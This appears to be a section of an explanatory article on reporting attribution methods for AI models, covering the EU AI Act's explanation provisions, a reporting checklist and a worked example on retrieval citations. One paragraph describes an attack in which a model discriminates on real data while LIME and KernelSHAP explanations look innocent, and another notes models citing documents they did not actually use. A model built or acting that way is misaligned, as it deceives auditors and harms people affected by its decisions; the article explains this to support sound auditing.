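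When nobody knows in advance which change to the input matters, attribution scores can help in choosing what to test. The report should then give the test results instead of the ranking. Readers learn more from "We replaced the ten highest-scoring words one at a time, and six of the replacements changed the answer" than from the ten scores, and they also learn that four replacements didn't change it.

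A range is appropriate when several defensible analyses give different estimates of the same quantity, such as 20% to 45% for the first paragraph's share of the credit. If the analyses measure different things, as with the scores of 0 and 0.4 for each mention of Sally, a range is misleading, and the researcher should report both scores and explain what each one measures.

Sometimes the right choice is to draw no conclusion, because the finding depends on a setting nobody can justify or because the test could not have detected an effect large enough to matter. An inconclusive analysis is still worth publishing, because if researchers report only the analyses that worked, readers will overestimate how often such analyses work.

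### How much depends on the claim

An attribution score used to shorten a prompt doesn't have to describe the model accurately, because users can judge the shortened prompt by its answers, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did. If the answers get worse, users can go back to the longer prompt and will have lost little.

A regulator or a rejected applicant has no such check. They see the explanation and the decision, and a wrong explanation can look like a right one. The company that supplies the explanation may also benefit from a particular answer. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which someone trains a model to discriminate on real data while LIME and KernelSHAP produce explanations that look innocent. Both methods query the model with unnatural combinations of inputs, so the model can give fair outputs for those and still discriminate on real data.

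Swapping names between real applications is harder to defeat this way, because the altered applications look like ordinary ones. For high-stakes claims, it therefore makes sense to rely on direct experiments that an outsider can repeat, and to use attribution scores only to decide what to test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act bear on such explanations. Neither mentions attention weights, attribution scores or circuits.

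The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that a provider, usually the developer, must draw up for a high-risk system. This includes the system's general logic, the main design decisions and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and how much its parameters matter. The provider must also assess the technical measures that deployers, the organisations using the system, need to interpret its outputs. Another item covers testing procedures and data, metrics, potentially discriminatory impacts, and signed and dated test reports. The results of a name-swapping experiment would fit under this item. A list of important tokens may not count as a description of the system's general logic, because it describes only particular inputs.

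Article 86 concerns individual decisions. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when three conditions hold:

- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers recruitment, for example. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.
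- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similarly significant degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

An employer might explain that the system ranked all applications and that a recruiter read only the top 50. If the employer adds that an application ranked low mainly because it lacked a certificate, that is a causal claim, which the employer can test by adding the certificate to the application and running the system again.

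The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), left the wording of both provisions unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The documentation duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those tied to the product laws in Annex I. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Article 113*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right it grants probably has little practical effect before then.

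The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market by the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### A checklist for the report

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items, R1 to R10, that every attribution study should report. The list is not an agreed standard. They fill it in for a credit-risk model and an image classifier, but treat attribution for large language models as an open problem, so several items need adapting for generated text.

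| Item | What to report | What to add for generated text |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training and the output explained | The exact words explained, whether the reply is fixed or newly sampled, and any hidden instructions from the developer |
| R2 | The unit scored, and any grouping or rescaling | Whether the model's own earlier words can receive credit |
| R3 | The baseline | The exact replacement text |
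| R4 | What it means for an input to be absent | Whether the altered prompt is still readable |
| R5 | The path, or how the method samples combinations | Nothing |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies | Nothing |
| R7 | Approximation error, samples, seeds and uncertainty | How much the replies vary when nothing changes |
| R8 | A check with random weights or shuffled training labels | A random ranking as a control, if neither check is possible |
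| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Stability when someone rewords the prompt |
| R10 | Known ways the method can fail in this setting | Repeated information, and answers from the model's memory |

R1, R2, R7, R8 and R9 need the most work. An image classifier has a fixed set of labels, but a language model's reply may contain hundreds of tokens, so the researcher has to choose which to explain. The unit being scored can be anything from part of a word to a whole document. If the prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate, Sarpong and Commey suggest that each example may need its own score.

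Researchers often can't run the checks in R8. Randomising the weights requires access to them, and shuffling the training labels means training the model again. Someone studying a commercial chatbot can do neither and should say so, because a blank could also mean that the check failed. For R9, researchers often measure stability by adding a little numerical noise to the input, which has no direct equivalent in words.

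R9 in the checklist asks for measures of both faithfulness and stability, but Sarpong and Commey report only the first for the credit-risk model. The checklist also has no item for the conclusion itself. It would help to add one sentence stating the claim and the inputs it covers, and another giving the share of defensible analyses that support the claim, as Mahale proposes for circuits.

Completing a checklist doesn't show that the conclusion is correct. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop auditing guidelines for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its outputs internally, but they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They also say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

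Lan and colleagues' main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues therefore propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and where guidelines develop from what proves useful. They also propose recording which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if a later study undermines an experiment, readers can see which other claims are in doubt.

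This is a position paper, so it offers no evidence that the platform would catch more errors than peer review does. The record of dependencies seems the most useful part for research on attention. For example, a claim that a feature made a head attend to a token depends on a particular dictionary of features, so any doubts about that dictionary also apply to the claim.

### A worked example: which sentence did the model rely on?

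Many AI assistants answer from retrieved documents and cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model may answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

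In an invented example, a tenant asks a property company's assistant how much notice to give before moving out. The assistant retrieves a six-sentence document. Sentence 2 says that tenants must give 60 days' notice, and sentence 5 says that anyone who gives less than 60 days' notice loses the deposit. The other four are about repairs. The model answers "60 days" and cites sentence 2. A researcher has to determine which sentence the model relied on.

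The researcher first makes the question precise by asking which sentences could be deleted from the document without changing the answer. The output is the probability of "60", the unit is a sentence, and "absent" means deleted. Deleting whole sentences leaves readable text, which avoids one of the usual problems with removal tests.

Leave-one-out gives sentence 2 a score of 0.03, sentence 5 a score of 0.01, and no other sentence more than 0.01. Deleting the whole document lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.07, which suggests that the model didn't answer from memory, despite the low scores. Six sentences form only 15 pairs, so the researcher tests them all.

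| Deleted | Probability of "60" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.91 |
| Sentence 5 | 0.93 |
| Sentences 2 and 5 | 0.08 |
| Any other pair | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| The whole document | 0.07 |

Either sentence 2 or sentence 5 is enough on its own. With the other four sentences left in place, the Shapley values are 0.44 for sentence 2 and 0.42 for sentence 5, which sum to the full difference of 0.86. These values have no sampling error, but they differ by only 0.02. When the researcher rewords the question in ten ways, sentence 2 ranks first six times and sentence 5 four times.

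Next, the researcher changes "60" to "45" in the document and collects 50 replies to each version:

| Changed to 45 | Replies of "45" | Replies of "60" | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Both sentences | 46 | 0 | 4 |
| Only sentence 2 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Only sentence 5 | 11 | 37 | 2 |

The model clearly takes the number from the document. When the two sentences conflict, it follows sentence 2 about three-quarters of the time, so anyone updating the document must change both. But the original document contained no conflict, so this result doesn't show that sentence 2 had three-quarters of the influence on the model's answer there.

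The citation of sentence 2 is correct, and the document as a whole passes the causal test of Wallat and colleagues, which is defined for documents. If we applied the test to single sentences by deleting them one at a time, neither would clearly count as a cause, although the answer depends on the pair.

A weak version of the final claim would be:

> The model took its answer from sentence 2, which had the highest importance score (0.44).

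The calculation is right, but the score doesn't support "took its answer from", and the sentence leaves out that sentence 5 scored 0.42. A sound version would be:

> On this prompt, the answer "60 days" depended on the document, which gives the notice period in sentences 2 and 5. Deleting either sentence left the probability of "60" above 0.9, and deleting both lowered it to 0.08. When both gave 45 days instead, the model answered "45" in 46 of 50 replies. These tests do not show which of the two sentences the model relied on when they agreed. The tests cover one question, one document and one version of the model.

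The company may also want to know whether its assistant generally answers from the documents it retrieves. To find out, the researcher could draw 200 questions at random from the logs, change the relevant fact wherever it appears in each document, and count how often the answer changes to match. If the answer changes to match 171 times, the company can say that the assistant followed the altered document in about 86% of cases, give or take 5 percentage points.
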